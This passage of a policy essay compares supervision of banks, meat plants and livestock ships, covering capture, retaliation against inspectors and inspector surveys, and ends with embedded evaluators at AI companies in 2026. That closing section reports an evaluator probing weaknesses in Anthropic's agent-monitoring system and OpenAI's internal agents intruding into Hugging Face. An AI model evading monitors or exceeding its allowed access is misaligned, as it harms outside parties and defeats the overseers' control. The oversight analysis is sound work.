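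The Fed also moved important decisions from individual teams to committees that include officials from other regional Reserve Banks and from Washington, so a bank would have to influence many people instead of one lead examiner. But committees can be slow, and at Silicon Valley Bank the wider group helped to postpone the lower rating. According to the Fed's review, officials in Washington also have a conflict because they take part in supervisory decisions and grade the Reserve Banks' supervision, so local staff may defer to them. In 2022 those officials rated San Francisco's programme for large banks "Strong", a few months before Silicon Valley Bank collapsed.

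### What the OCC did not write down

GAO's *Large Bank Supervision* (2019) examined the OCC's defences against capture. The OCC then had about 720 examiners for 20 large banks. It required several people to review each examination's conclusions and let examiners appeal to an independent ombudsman. But it did not require teams to record their internal debates or the conversations with bankers that influenced their decisions. It also told staff to delete earlier drafts.

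GAO looked at the papers from three examinations. In two, examiners had proposed formal findings that did not appear in the final letter to the bank, and the papers did not explain how the team decided to drop them. One final letter was the ninth draft, and the other eight were gone. There may have been good reasons for every change, but nobody could check whether there were. Three examinations are too few to show how often findings were dropped without explanation.

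Bankers sometimes bypassed the examiners and went to their superiors. Six of the 69 staff GAO interviewed said some OCC executives preferred to deal with the bank themselves and might not tell the examination team. Some bankers earned bonuses for avoiding formal findings, which gave them a reason to push for an informal recommendation instead. The OCC did not track those recommendations and generally did not check whether banks followed them. The inspectors' spoken warnings at Hallmark had the same weakness.

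GAO made nine recommendations. The OCC disagreed with five, agreed with one and took no position on the other three. It argued that talking to bankers is an essential part of the job and has nothing to do with capture. Talking to bankers is essential, but that is a weak argument against taking notes. The OCC acknowledged that it knew of no storage problems or extra costs that keeping drafts would cause.

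GAO also criticised the OCC for measuring its risk of capture only by the tone of its press coverage and how often examiners rotated, and ignoring how many staff were leaving for banks. The Federal Reserve was better at recording disputes, and one Reserve Bank sent a note-taker to meetings about examination findings. However, GAO's *Large Bank Supervision* (2017) found that the Fed had not finished setting up a system for managing risks such as capture.

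### The complaint about trivial findings

Banks have a different complaint, that examiners have too much power and use it on the wrong things. Examination findings are secret, so a bank that considers one unfair cannot argue its case in public. A poor rating for management can prevent a bank from buying another, even if its capital and profits are sound. Examiners can therefore get their way without proving that the bank broke a rule. The banking lawyer Jeremy Newell argued in testimony to the House Oversight Committee (2023) that examination had come to resemble management consulting and that examiners should concentrate on core financial risks.

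Silicon Valley Bank's record gives this some support. When it failed, it had 31 open findings from its supervisors, not counting four on consumer protection. Only seven concerned liquidity or interest rates, while 15 concerned computer systems, data and outside suppliers. Weak cybersecurity can ruin a bank too, but these findings took up the attention of managers who had more urgent problems. The OCC's review of Wells Fargo likewise criticised examiners for concentrating on the bank's processes instead of the information those processes produced.

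But a finding about process can be important. A working complaint system at Wells Fargo would have helped reveal the false accounts. Customers had paid only about $2.6 million in fees on those accounts, so the problem looked small beside the bank's profits. The scandal later cost Wells Fargo billions of dollars in penalties and led the Fed to cap its growth from 2018 to 2025.

### Changes in 2025 and 2026

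Michelle Bowman, who became the Fed's vice chair for supervision in June 2025, has largely accepted the banks' complaint. That autumn she told Fed supervisors to prioritize material financial risks and not to spend too much time on procedures and paperwork. She also told them to rely as far as possible on the work of a bank's other regulators. This avoids duplication, but at JPMorgan the Fed had noticed a risk that the OCC missed.

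Bowman also announced plans to cut the supervision and regulation staff at the Fed's headquarters by about 30%, to roughly 350 people, by the end of 2026. The cut does not directly apply to examiners employed by the regional Reserve Banks. The Fed's total supervision staff had already fallen by 3% between 2016 and 2022, while the banking industry's assets grew by 37%.

In October 2025 the OCC and the FDIC proposed to limit formal findings mostly to practices that could materially harm a bank's finances and to violations of law. Examiners would find it harder to object to a weakness before they could show what it might cost the bank. The OCC's 2010 finding on Wells Fargo's complaint system might not have met this standard.

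The Fed changed its rating system for large banks in November 2025. A bank can now count as "well managed" with one deficient rating out of three, as long as that rating is not in the lowest category. The Fed also dropped the presumption that a deficient rating leads to enforcement. Supporters argue that one weakness in governance should not outweigh strong capital and liquidity. Silicon Valley Bank would have counted as well managed under the new test with its August 2022 ratings, because only its governance was rated deficient.

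Barr, who remained a Fed governor after giving up the supervision post, opposed the change. He has warned that smaller staffs and tighter limits will make examiners slower to act, and that management problems often appear before financial losses. Bowman's supporters can answer that the old system had more staff and gave examiners wider discretion, yet still failed to prevent Silicon Valley Bank's collapse. Her instruction to concentrate on financial risks might have led examiners to the bank's bonds sooner, but a higher standard of proof would have given them another reason to wait before acting on what they found.

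## Testimony and surveys of inspectors about retaliation

In the earlier worked example, an inspector could lose money by staying silent but lost nothing by reporting. Real inspectors can lose their jobs for reporting. Let *r* be the chance that a report leads to retaliation and *R* be what the retaliation costs the inspector. A single inspector then gains by staying silent when

*kG* + *rR* > *qL*.

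With a 10% chance of exposure, silence cost the inspector an expected $0.2m. If retaliation for reporting would cost the inspector $2m, a 10% chance of it gives reporting the same expected cost and cancels that deterrent, even if the firm offers no favours. When an agency punishes its own inspectors for reporting, the firm can therefore get their silence without paying for it.

### Carmen Segarra

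In October 2011 the New York Fed hired Carmen Segarra, a lawyer with more than 13 years' experience in bank compliance, and placed her on its team inside Goldman Sachs. She was assigned to determine whether Goldman had a firm-wide policy on conflicts of interest, as Federal Reserve guidance recommended. She secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings, and ProPublica and the radio programme *This American Life* reported on the recordings in 2014.

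According to the minutes of one meeting, a Goldman executive told examiners that the bank had no single policy on conflicts of interest. In April 2012 the executive who managed conflicts told Segarra that the bank had no definition of a conflict of interest. Segarra concluded that Goldman lacked a policy. She and another examiner say that the New York Fed's compliance specialists at other banks agreed. In May a colleague pointed to a section on conflicts in Goldman's published code of conduct. Two compliance experts told ProPublica that the code fell short of the Fed's guidance, but it did make Segarra's conclusion seem overstated.

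Michael Silva, who led the team at Goldman, tried to change Segarra's mind in a tense 40-minute meeting. He suggested she say that Goldman had the basic pieces of a policy but had to improve it dramatically. Segarra refused, but said her superiors could overrule her once she had submitted her finding. About a week later, Silva dismissed her.

Silva was also under pressure. He had objected to a deal in which Goldman helped a Spanish bank appear better capitalised, and the New York Fed's general counsel had restrained him. He told Segarra that he would lose the argument over conflicts too if she kept insisting there was no policy.

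The New York Fed says it dismissed Segarra entirely because of her performance. The recordings give this some support, since she sometimes interrupted people, including her bosses, and colleagues had complained about her manner. But her supervisor had also advised her not to say "definitely" unless others agreed. If an agency counts disagreement as poor performance, its explanation and hers can both be true. (Beim's report had urged the New York Fed to hire people who would speak up.)

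Goldman said it had long had a comprehensive approach to conflicts of interest, and that Segarra had applied unsuccessfully for jobs there. After the recordings came out, Goldman banned employees from trading individual stocks and bonds in certain situations, according to ProPublica.

### Why Segarra lost in court

Segarra sued the New York Fed and three colleagues under 12 U.S.C. 1831j. This law bars a Federal Reserve Bank from firing an employee for providing information about a possible violation of a law or regulation. It also covers information about gross mismanagement, abuse of authority and some other kinds of wrongdoing.

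The federal district court in Manhattan dismissed Carmen Segarra's case in April 2014, even though the judge had to assume at that stage that her account was true (*Carmen Segarra v. Federal Reserve Bank of New York et al*, 2014). The judge held that the law protects someone who provides information, and that refusing to change a finding does not count as providing information.

Segarra's finding concerned a Federal Reserve letter, SR 08-08, which used the word "should" and never "must" in describing what banks were to do. The Fed had not put the letter through public consultation or published it in the Code of Federal Regulations. The judge therefore ruled that it was only advice, so a bank that ignored it had not violated a "law or regulation". Segarra replied that she had also reported breaches of laws, but she had alleged in her complaint that the New York Fed dismissed her over SR 08-08.

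The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit upheld the dismissal in 2015 and agreed that Segarra could not sue her colleagues individually under this law (Justia, *Segarra v. Federal Reserve Bank of N.Y*, 2015). Neither court decided whether the New York Fed had retaliated against her.

The ruling is a reasonable reading of the statute, but it leaves a large gap in protection. Much of an examiner's work is judging banks against guidance, and the statute may not protect an examiner who reports a breach of guidance. The same gap could affect government evaluators at AI developers if most of the standards they apply are voluntary.

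In 2006 the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment does not protect what government employees say as part of their official duties. Secrecy also makes it harder for an examiner to appeal to the public. The New York Fed asked the judge to remove parts of Segarra's complaint from the public file because they contained confidential supervisory information.

### Dean Wyatt

In March 2010, Dean Wyatt, a veterinarian with FSIS, told a U.S. House subcommittee about his work at two slaughterhouses. At the Seaboard pig plant in Oklahoma, he had seen workers drive pigs so fast that the animals fell on a slippery floor, and a handler beat a pig that could not get up. He recorded violations, as the rules required.

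Dean Wyatt's district office refused to support one record and told him it would demote him for two weeks. After the beating, he and another veterinarian received a letter of reprimand. Managers told him to spend less time on animal handling because, he said, he was finding too many problems. When he submitted another record, they insisted he could not have seen what he described and told him to transfer or lose his job. The Government Accountability Project, which helped Wyatt prepare his testimony, writes in *Dean Wyatt* that he was at Seaboard from March 2007 to May 2008.

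Wyatt eventually covered Bushway Packing, a calf slaughterhouse in Vermont. He suspended its operations three times for serious cruelty, and each time the plant reopened. The Government Accountability Project reports that his superiors ordered him to take remedial training and that an industry newsletter made this public. An undercover Humane Society investigator then filmed workers skinning a calf that was still alive. The film shows a government inspector warning them that "Doc", meaning Wyatt, would shut the plant if he knew.

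The department shut down Bushway and opened a criminal investigation. The film strongly supports what Wyatt said about Bushway but does not directly prove his account of Oklahoma.

Dennis Kucinich, the subcommittee's chairman, said that in 2008 FSIS had answered questions about Wyatt by disparaging his competence. At the hearing, Jerold Mande of the Agriculture Department said the new administration would not tolerate retaliation and had begun investigating Wyatt's treatment. Kucinich asked him more than once whether FSIS had smeared Wyatt, and Mande did not answer directly.

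The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 covered federal employees like Wyatt, but courts had narrowed it in a way that particularly hurt inspectors. In *Willis v. Department of Agriculture* (1998), an appeals court refused to protect an official who had reported farms for breaking conservation rules, because checking those farms was his job, just as recording cruelty was Wyatt's.

Congress largely reversed this in 2012. However, employees whose main job is to investigate and disclose wrongdoing still have to prove that their employer acted in reprisal, a harder test than most federal employees face. Many inspectors may be subject to this harder test.

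Wyatt also asked for an ombudsman, because an inspector whose supervisor always sides with the plant has nowhere else to go.

### Lynn Simpson

Lynn Simpson (2024) writes that she had sailed on 57 long voyages as a livestock ship's veterinarian. In June 2012 she became a technical adviser in the Australian agriculture department's Animal Welfare Branch. At her department head's request, she wrote a 44-page submission to a review of export standards, The Canberra Times reports. It included photographs of animals suffocating in crowded conditions.

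In 2013 the department published the submission on its website, apparently by mistake. Exporters accused her of siding with animal welfare groups. She said the department gradually isolated her, sanitised her evidence and removed her from her position within weeks (Beef Central, 2016). She called this a "form of corruption" on behalf of the industry.

The department replied that it had not sacked her, according to The Mandarin's *Agriculture Dept responds to 'employment matter' of too-honest vet* (2016). This is consistent with her main complaint, since an employer can remove someone from a post without dismissing them. The department closed the Animal Welfare Branch in 2013, so she might have lost the post anyway, but the closure would not explain why the department acted within weeks of the submission's publication.

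Simpson's dispute does not seem to have led to a court ruling. Australia's main whistleblower law for federal officials, the Public Interest Disclosure Act, took effect only in January 2014. Even if it had been in force, it might not have helped her much, because it protects people who disclose wrongdoing, and Simpson had written a report that her employer requested and then published. Segarra and Wyatt had a similar difficulty, because they too got into trouble by doing work their agencies had assigned.

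### The firm or the agency?

In June 2000 Stuart Alexander, who owned a sausage factory in San Leandro, California, shot dead two federal meat inspectors and a state inspector who were visiting the factory. A jury convicted him of murder. This is an extreme case of retaliation by a firm. A resident inspector would spend far more time near an angry owner than these visitors did, but would also have more chance to notice that the owner was dangerous.

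Firms usually retaliate in much milder ways. The Nation's *Safe Meat Requires Humane Slaughter* reports that partitions put up at Seaboard stopped inspectors from watching workers unload pigs. Wyatt also said that foremen laughed at him as he walked past, and that one told a worker to ignore his instructions. He blamed his superiors, because the foremen had seen the district office overrule him. He told Congress that the "dents in my armor" came from FSIS management, not the plant.

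The inspector's own agency made the damaging decision in all three cases, but the firms' involvement varied. Exporters openly objected to Simpson. According to the Government Accountability Project, the district office accepted Seaboard's version of events. Segarra blamed her superiors, and the published accounts of her case do not show that Goldman asked for her dismissal. An agency may punish an inspector because a firm complained, because it expects a complaint, or because its managers dislike conflict.

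Exporters have more direct power over the shipboard vets they hire. Vets Against Live Export says exporters have bullied these vets for decades, but the chair of the exporters' council denies it.

The law protects inspectors better against retaliation by firms than against retaliation by their own agencies. Assaulting, resisting or intimidating a meat inspector on duty is a federal crime. An agency can punish an inspector with a poor appraisal or a transfer, and these are hard to challenge because they are ordinary management decisions.

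### What surveys asked, and who answered

Three cases cannot show how common retaliation is, and they are unusual because the inspectors spoke publicly. Surveys also reach inspectors who did not, and the best one followed Segarra's case. American Banker's *Watchdog Finds 'Significant Variability' in Oversight Between Fed Banks* reports that the Federal Reserve asked its inspector general for a review in November 2014, after ProPublica's investigation.

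The Federal Reserve Office of Inspector General's *Opportunities Exist to Increase Employees' Willingness to Share Their Views* (2016) surveyed all 1,029 people who supervised large financial institutions at ten regional Reserve Banks, and 737 (72%) replied. About 72% of respondents agreed with the statement "It is safe to speak up at the Federal Reserve Bank." The survey company's norm for a similar statement across all industries was 60%.

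Staff gave less reassuring answers when the inspector general asked about speaking to particular people. About 84% felt comfortable expressing views to their own manager. The survey also asked whether they felt comfortable sharing views with their Reserve Bank's management and with the Fed's system-wide decision-makers, and if not, what the main obstacle was:

| Answer | Reserve Bank management | System-wide decision-makers |
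|---|---|---|
| Comfortable sharing views | 54.1% | 43.1% |
| Fear of not being seen as a team player | 13.0% | 8.3% |
| Need complete confidence in own view first | 12.3% | 13.2% |
| Don't think anyone would act on it | 8.5% | 18.7% |
| Fear of retaliation | 8.5% | 7.5% |
| Unsure how to communicate it | 3.4% | 9.2% |

The 8.5% who named fear of retaliation by their Reserve Bank's management amount to about 63 people. Others may have feared it too but chosen another obstacle as the main one. The fear of not looking like a team player could be a milder form of the same fear, since appraisals and promotions may depend on looking like one. But the figures also show that many examiners keep quiet because they expect no action if they speak up.

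Results varied widely between teams. On one New York team, only three of the six people who replied said it was safe to speak, and one felt that management highly valued their opinions. The inspector general's interviews are more informative. Of 18 current and former team members, four brought lawyers, and more than a quarter said they did not or would not share their views for fear of retaliation by the team's managers. Two said that finding weaknesses at the bank would interfere with their leaders' efforts to build a relationship with it.

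Examiners can also face pressure to make their findings more severe. One examiner described being told before an examination how severe its findings needed to be. An agency that wants to look tough could punish an examiner for finding too little.

Willingness to speak up does not guarantee good supervision. Staff at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco gave some of the most favourable answers, and 76% said it was safe to speak up. Seven years later, Silicon Valley Bank failed under its supervision. Many of those staff had probably left by then, but protection from retaliation cannot correct a mistake that everyone shares, such as underestimating a bank's risks.

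A more recent survey of bank regulators, reported in the FDIC Office of Inspector General's *Special Inquiry of the FDIC's Workplace Culture with Respect to Harassment* (2025), is less useful here because the inquiry was about harassment. Most respondents felt safe, valued and respected, but an examiner can feel safe from harassment by colleagues and still worry about what a manager will do with an unwelcome finding.

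### Food safety staff

In March 2010 the Union of Concerned Scientists (2010) surveyed staff at FSIS and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), along with a small group of Agriculture Department researchers. Of 7,911 eligible people, 1,710 (21.6%) replied, a much lower rate than at the Federal Reserve. Among FSIS staff, 1,099 of 4,929 (22.3%) replied.

*Driving the Fox from the Henhouse* (Larson and Nusser, 2010) gives some of the reasons staff did not respond. The invitations to FSIS staff went by email, which many inspectors seldom used. Some staff suspected a scam, and others wanted a supervisor's permission before they answered. An FDA official also circulated a message headed "Unsanctioned Survey". People with complaints may have been more willing to reply, and people who feared their managers less willing, so the results could be biased in either direction.

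The Union of Concerned Scientists asked about "situations where corporate interests have forced the withdrawal or significant modification" of an agency policy or action meant to protect consumers or public health. A quarter of those who answered (301 people) said they had personally experienced this frequently or occasionally in the past year. They make up about 4% of everyone eligible for the survey, so the true share is at least that high if they answered accurately. Nearly as many (24%) said the same about members of Congress. Ten per cent said decision-makers had frequently or occasionally asked them to "inappropriately exclude or alter technical information or conclusions" in a scientific document.

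These answers concern interference rather than retaliation. An agency can withdraw an inspector's finding without punishing the inspector, as the OCC may have done when it dropped examiners' proposed findings. The closest question to retaliation was about whistleblower protections. Government Accountability Project's *Survey Results From FDA, USDA Workers Eye-Opening* reports that 70% of respondents thought strong protections would improve food safety, while 2% thought they would worsen it. The question did not measure how many respondents had suffered retaliation.

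### A formal right to disagree

The NRC's inspector general has surveyed the agency's staff every few years since 1998 about its safety culture, including whether they feel able to raise concerns. Resident inspectors make up about one in twenty NRC employees, so the agency-wide results could be favorable even if most resident inspectors were afraid to raise concerns.

An NRC employee who disagrees with an agency decision can also submit a written argument, which the agency calls a differing professional opinion. A panel that did not take part in the decision reviews it, a senior manager then rules on it, and the employee can appeal. In 2013 Michael Peck, a former senior resident inspector at the Diablo Canyon plant in California, submitted one arguing that nearby earthquake faults could shake the reactors harder than their licence allowed. The NRC rejected his argument in 2014.

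Peck's case shows that a resident inspector can take a disagreement to the top of the agency, but it does not show that doing so is safe. The three dissenters at Davis-Besse decided that a formal objection was not worth filing, and other staff may decide the same.

In 2016, the Federal Reserve had no procedure like the NRC's for bringing an examiner's dissent to its decision-makers, and its inspector general recommended creating one. Segarra had offered to submit her finding and let her superiors overrule it. Such a procedure would have kept her finding on file with their reasons for rejecting it.

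### How to measure retaliation

A better survey would cover events instead of feelings. An agency could ask inspectors whether, in the past year, anyone had threatened them, reassigned them or lowered their appraisal after they recorded a finding, and whether the pressure came from the firm or from their own managers. Inspectors might still hesitate to answer honestly.

One way around this is to have each inspector toss a coin in private, answer yes if it lands heads, and tell the truth if it lands tails. A yes then doesn't show that the inspector experienced retaliation. But if 56% of the group say yes, about 12% have probably experienced it, because about 50 points come from heads and the other six are 12% of the half who told the truth. The coin toss makes the estimate less precise. With 737 replies, as in the Federal Reserve survey, the margin of error would be about seven percentage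 points either way.

Even honest answers record only what inspectors believe, and an inspector may mistake a deserved bad appraisal for retaliation. Personnel records could help to tell the two apart. An agency could have independent inspectors recheck a random sample of sites, as Duflo and colleagues did in Gujarat, to find out which of the original findings were right. It could then compare the next two years of personnel records for inspectors who had correctly reported serious faults and those who had missed them. If the inspectors who were right received worse appraisals or more unwanted transfers, that would be strong evidence of retaliation.

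This would require the agency to keep inspectors' original drafts, which the OCC told its staff to delete. Without those drafts, an inspector who gave in to pressure and removed a fault from a report would look the same as one who never saw it. Complaint records could not reveal these cases either, because an inspector who gives in usually has no punishment to complain about.

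## Trade records: how importing countries strengthen or weaken inspection

An importing country's government also has some influence over inspectors in the exporting country, because it can refuse shipments of goods such as beef. It may demand stricter inspection, or it may buy from another country when inspection interferes with trade.

### How one country approves another's inspectors

American law forbids importing meat unless the exporting country's rules protect consumers as well as American rules do. A finding that they do is called equivalence. The foreign system can differ in its details. FSIS's *Determining Initial and Reinstating the Equivalence of Foreign Food Safety Inspection Systems* traces the principle of equivalence to a World Trade Organization agreement.

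According to FSIS's *Australia's Meat Safety Enhancement Program; Notice of Affirmation of Equivalence Decision* (2011), an exporting country's national government must run the inspection system and supervise slaughter directly and continuously. FSIS reads the country's laws and visits its plants before approving it. After approval, FSIS reviews documents at least once a year, audits the system on site at least every three years and reinspects meat at American ports (FSIS 2013). FSIS's *Individual Sanitary Measure (ISM) Equivalence Determinations* (2022) explains that a country must also ask permission before changing an inspection procedure for meat bound for the United States.

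These rules give FSIS a lot of power over foreign inspectors, but it sees little of their daily work. Its auditors come every three years, so between visits it has to trust the inspectors on site.

### Australia hands some inspection to company staff

In 1996 Australia asked the United States to accept meat from plants where company employees did part of the inspection. The US Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS) refused in November 1997 because the plan had too little government oversight. Australia then promised to station a government inspector near the end of every slaughter line to check each carcass for dung and other defects, and FSIS accepted the revised plan in June 1999. This is a well-documented case of an importing country pressing for stricter inspection.

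Most written comments to FSIS still opposed the plan, according to the agency's *Australia's Meat Safety Enhancement Program (MSEP)* (1999). The Government Accountability Project passed on ten allegations from Australian whistleblowers. One was that government staff had found more than twice as many defects as the company had recorded. Australian officials replied that they had no evidence of manipulated sampling. Another allegation was that Australia had already said it might withdraw the new inspectors if overseas authorities agreed. If that was true, the inspectors' jobs existed mainly to satisfy importing countries.

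European buyers also had some influence, because a plant that sells to several countries has to satisfy the strictest of them. Two of the five plants Australia had picked for the original trial stayed out because they wanted to remain on the European Union's list of approved suppliers.

No plant tried the revised system until 2006. Company employees examined the heads and organs, government veterinarians checked their work and decided doubtful cases, and a government inspector looked at every carcass. One beef plant ran two six-week trials, and Australia compared it with eight conventionally inspected plants, chosen as the best performers. FSIS found nothing wrong with the 39 lots of the plant's beef that it reinspected at American ports.

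The salmonella results, part of the evidence for changing a country's inspection system, were less reassuring than FSIS made them sound. In the 19 weeks after the second trial, two of 479 samples tested positive. FSIS gives this as a rate of 0.01%, well below the 0.12% at the eight comparison plants, but the correct rate is about 0.4%, more than three times that of the comparison plants. Two positives could easily be bad luck, and 0.4% was still within the American limit of 1%.

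The bigger weakness is that the evidence came from a single volunteer plant. In January 2011 Australia told FSIS it would extend the system to every plant exporting beef, sheep or goat meat to the United States. FSIS affirmed its approval that March and promised extra checks at the ports as more plants joined.

Objections followed within days, according to Food Safety News' *Australia's Privatized Meat Inspection Questioned* (2011). Australia had based its standards on the American pilot in pig plants, which government auditors criticised in 2013. Food & Water Watch, a consumer group, then asked whether FSIS would withdraw approvals that relied on the pilot, according to Food Safety News' *Food & Water Watch Raises Concerns Over Meat Imports From Australia* (2013). The group also asked about European objections to the Australian system and an Australian offer to address them by using third-party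 inspectors.

Food & Water Watch (2014) petitioned FSIS to revoke the approval. Hauter reports in *Australian Government Letter Supports Food & Water Watch Claims* that four days later the head of Australia's meat inspection service asked FSIS to modify the approval. The petition was still open in October 2021, when Food & Water Watch (2021) complained of a recent sharp rise in contamination in Australian meat. The worry is legitimate, but the system had been in use for a decade by then, so a recent rise may have had another cause.

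Equivalence can therefore lower standards as well as raise them. Once the United States let company staff sort carcasses in its own pilot plants, it had little basis for refusing meat from Australian plants that did much the same. Australia wanted to use fewer government inspectors, and the United States allowed this but had not asked for it.

### Brazil's bribed inspectors

On 17 March 2017, Brazilian police raided meat companies that they accused of bribing government inspectors to approve spoiled meat and sign export certificates without proper checks. The agriculture ministry suspended 33 officials, and 21 plants came under investigation. China, Chile, the European Union and others quickly blocked some or all Brazilian meat.

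China reopened its market to most plants about a week later. The United States instead began inspecting all Brazilian meat at its ports, and turned away 11% of the fresh beef, compared with about 1% of shipments from other countries. It banned fresh Brazilian beef from June 2017 until February 2020.

Both countries' consumers were at risk, so the difference probably had more to do with supply. China bought a great deal of meat from Brazil and would have struggled to replace it. The United States had been buying Brazilian fresh beef for less than a year, and American ranchers were glad to see less of it. (The American port results were also bad enough to justify a ban on their own.)

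The United States had approved Brazil's fresh beef in August 2016, seven months before the raids, so its review had not exposed the bribery. A certificate from a bribed inspector looks the same as one from an honest inspector. The police found the bribes, which foreign buyers could not have detected by testing the meat.

### The *Cormo Express*

On 5 August 2003 the *Cormo Express* left Fremantle for Saudi Arabia with 57,937 sheep. The Saudi authorities refused the shipment, saying too many of the sheep had scabby mouth, a viral disease that causes sores. A Saudi vet first put the share at 30% and later lowered it to 6% (eFeedLink, 2003). Australia had no good way to contest either figure. It had never signed the agreement meant to govern the trade, which set no acceptable level of scabby mouth and no procedure for disputes.

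Jordan and the United Arab Emirates also refused the sheep, and Pakistan would not take them even as a gift, according to Ansley. The Australian government bought the sheep back for US$4.5 million. In October it gave them to Eritrea with $1 million and 3,000 tons of feed (eFeedLink, *Australia's Live Sheep Exports Plunge to 12-Year Low*, 2003). By then 5,691 sheep, nearly 10%, had died during 80 days at sea (LiveCorp, *National livestock exports mortality summary 2003*, 2004).

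Some people suspected that Saudi Arabia was punishing Australia for supporting the American occupation of Iraq. Australian officials denied this, according to Animal People's *No happy endings likely in three-month sheep-at-sea saga*, and the suspicion remains unproven. The commercial damage is much better documented. Australia's sheep exports fell by more than 55% that September.

After Australia lost the Saudi market, the official inquiry recommended stricter oversight of exporters. The Department of Agriculture, Fisheries and Forestry's *Livestock Export Review* (2003) recommended putting a vet on every voyage of more than ten days, reporting directly to the government. It also recommended that the government, instead of the exporter, hire the vets who prepared animals for export. It advised against resuming the Saudi trade without written terms that covered testing and provided a destination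 for rejected animals. Australia did not fully adopt this advice, since exporters were still hiring the accredited vets two decades later.

### The Indonesian suspension

On 30 May 2011, Australian television showed workers in Indonesia slaughtering cattle with great cruelty. Three days later, the agriculture minister, Joe Ludwig, restricted exports to 12 named places there. On 7 June, he suspended all livestock exports to Indonesia for six months, without consulting the Indonesian government. He lifted the ban after a month, when a new system made exporters responsible for how their animals were treated up to the point of slaughter.

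In June 2020 the Federal Court ruled that the suspension was invalid and that the minister had committed misfeasance in public office, a serious abuse of official power. The government did not appeal (Pattison, Lawrence and Vieceli, *Key takeaways for government decision makers following the decision in Brett Cattle*). The court found that a minister who understood his powers would have consulted Indonesia and allowed exceptions for exporters who could protect their cattle. It did not object to restricting the trade.

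Both sides later accepted that the ban had cost Australia 88,000 cattle exports in 2011. They disagreed about the next two years, when Indonesia cut its import quota sharply:

| Year | Quota | Cattle imported from Australia |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | – | 751,143 |
| 2010 | 452,000 (announced in July) | 514,935 |
| 2011 | 500,000 | about 412,000 |
| 2012 | 283,000 | 276,295 |
| 2013 | 267,000 (abolished in September) | 448,950 |

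The cattle producers argued that the ban had caused the lower quotas by destroying Indonesia's trust in Australia. They lost in 2025, and Colvin, Stewart and Anderson (2026) dismissed their appeal in May 2026, in *Brett Cattle Company Pty Ltd v Minister for Agriculture, Fisheries and Forestry*. Indonesia had been cutting imports since January 2010 under a plan to produce nearly all its own beef. A 2011 census counted 14.8 million cattle, already above the plan's 2014 target.

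The ban offended Indonesia's government, but the evidence of reprisal is second-hand. In April 2012 Australian diplomats reported that Indonesian businesspeople thought the agriculture ministry was holding imports down partly in revenge. Six weeks later a briefing for the head of Australia's agriculture department said the low quota was not a response to the ban. Resentment may have played some part, but nobody can now prove it, because the producers did not argue retaliation in court and neither side had access to the Indonesian government's internal papers.

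Officials can act on a fear of reprisal even if it is mistaken. The April report gave anyone in Canberra who read it a reason to hesitate before the next suspension, and the risk of a lawsuit has been a second reason since 2020. But neither the diplomatic reports nor the judgment describes Indonesia asking Australia to inspect less.

The evidence of resistance from Saudi Arabia is better. Australia extended the new slaughter controls to its other markets in 2012. Exporters blame the controls for the loss of the Saudi sheep trade that year, because the Saudi government would not accept them. Australia kept the controls anyway.

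### Observers at foreign borders

Foreign governments have sometimes kept Australia's shipboard observers off voyages, though apparently not to hide anything. Border restrictions prevented 16 deployments in 2023, according to the Inspector-General of Animal Welfare and Live Animal Exports. More than four times as many did not go ahead because exporters said the ship had no spare cabin.

The best-documented restrictions were China's. Of the 38 voyages that qualified for an observer between May and September 2022, 11 went to China, where Covid restrictions kept observers off the ships (Vets Against Live Export's *3/5 INDEPENDENT Summaries PUBLISHED; ONLY 5/85 VOYAGES HAD AN IO* (2022)). China was restricting travellers of all kinds at the time. An observer sailed there in January 2024, but the Department of Agriculture, Fisheries and Forestry did not publish the summary until July 2025 (*Report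 243* (2025)).

Visas have also been a problem, mainly because the department often needs them at very short notice. Under a policy in force since July 2026, it contacts exporters earlier to plan deployments (Department of Agriculture, Fisheries and Forestry (2026)), which should help.

Australia itself kept observers away from the Red Sea. It paused deployments to the whole Middle East on 9 October 2023, two days after the Hamas attack on Israel. In November it resumed them for the Persian Gulf and the Gulf of Oman but not for the Red Sea or Israel, according to the Department of Agriculture, Fisheries and Forestry (2023). The official responsible told a hearing that he had made the decision under workplace safety law, Beef Central reports. As a result, the government had no observer on the *Bahijah* during the emergency in January 2024, when the department ordered the ship back to Australia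 with thousands of sheep and cattle on board. The Japanese government likewise had nobody watching on site during the Fukushima emergency.

### What decides the direction

Importing countries press for stricter inspection mainly when a failure would harm their own people. Americans eat Australian beef, so FSIS cared who checked the carcasses. Sheep overheating on the way to the Gulf does not harm the people who buy them, and the demand for observers came from Australian television viewers. An unsafe AI model could harm its users abroad, which makes it more like contaminated beef. Even a strict importing country protects only what it values. Saudi Arabia's strictness about scabby mouth, for example, kept the sheep at sea for months.

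A buyer with other suppliers can make more credible threats, whether it wants stricter or looser inspection. The United States could manage without Brazilian beef and held out for more than two years, while China gave way within days. But a buyer that cares little about welfare can also switch suppliers to avoid a strict seller. Indonesia looked for cattle elsewhere after the 2011 ban. Australia then had to choose between its standards and its sales, and in 2011 and 2012 it mostly kept its standards.

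Buyers also need to be able to see the results. A port laboratory can find salmonella regardless of what the inspector wrote, which limits how far an exporting country can relax inspection without its customers noticing. But no test on arrival can show how hot the sheep were in the second week of the voyage. A foreign buyer who wanted to know would depend on the observer's report, and a summary published 18 months later is too late to affect the purchase.

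## On-site assessments at AI developers in 2026

The evaluators who worked inside AI companies in 2026 came from private organisations and had no government authority. Companies let them in by agreement and could decline to invite them back. The evaluators could not demand documents, question anyone under oath or stop a training run. Their main power was the right to publish their findings, usually after the company had redacted confidential information.

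### The first two visits

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit that evaluates frontier AI models, carried out the first embedded assessment in March 2026. According to Charnock and colleagues, one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic trying to defeat part of the system that monitors the company's internal AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own, such as writing and running code). The employee found several weaknesses that Anthropic had not known about. The test covered only part of the monitoring system, so it could not show whether the rest was sound.

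The second visit followed the intrusion into Hugging Face by OpenAI's internal models. In July and August, staff from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how the agents had behaved. They could not query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. There was far too much material for a small team to read, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. Future inspectors will probably face the same problem, because agents produce records much faster than people can read them.

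Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators who already have access and know a company's systems could respond faster to an incident like this, much as the NRC's resident inspectors can at a reactor.

### The September promises

Details of the Hugging Face intrusion alarmed many people in the field, and in September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators on an ongoing basis. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded on 12 September by promising independent evaluators "employee-like access". Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support but committed to very little.

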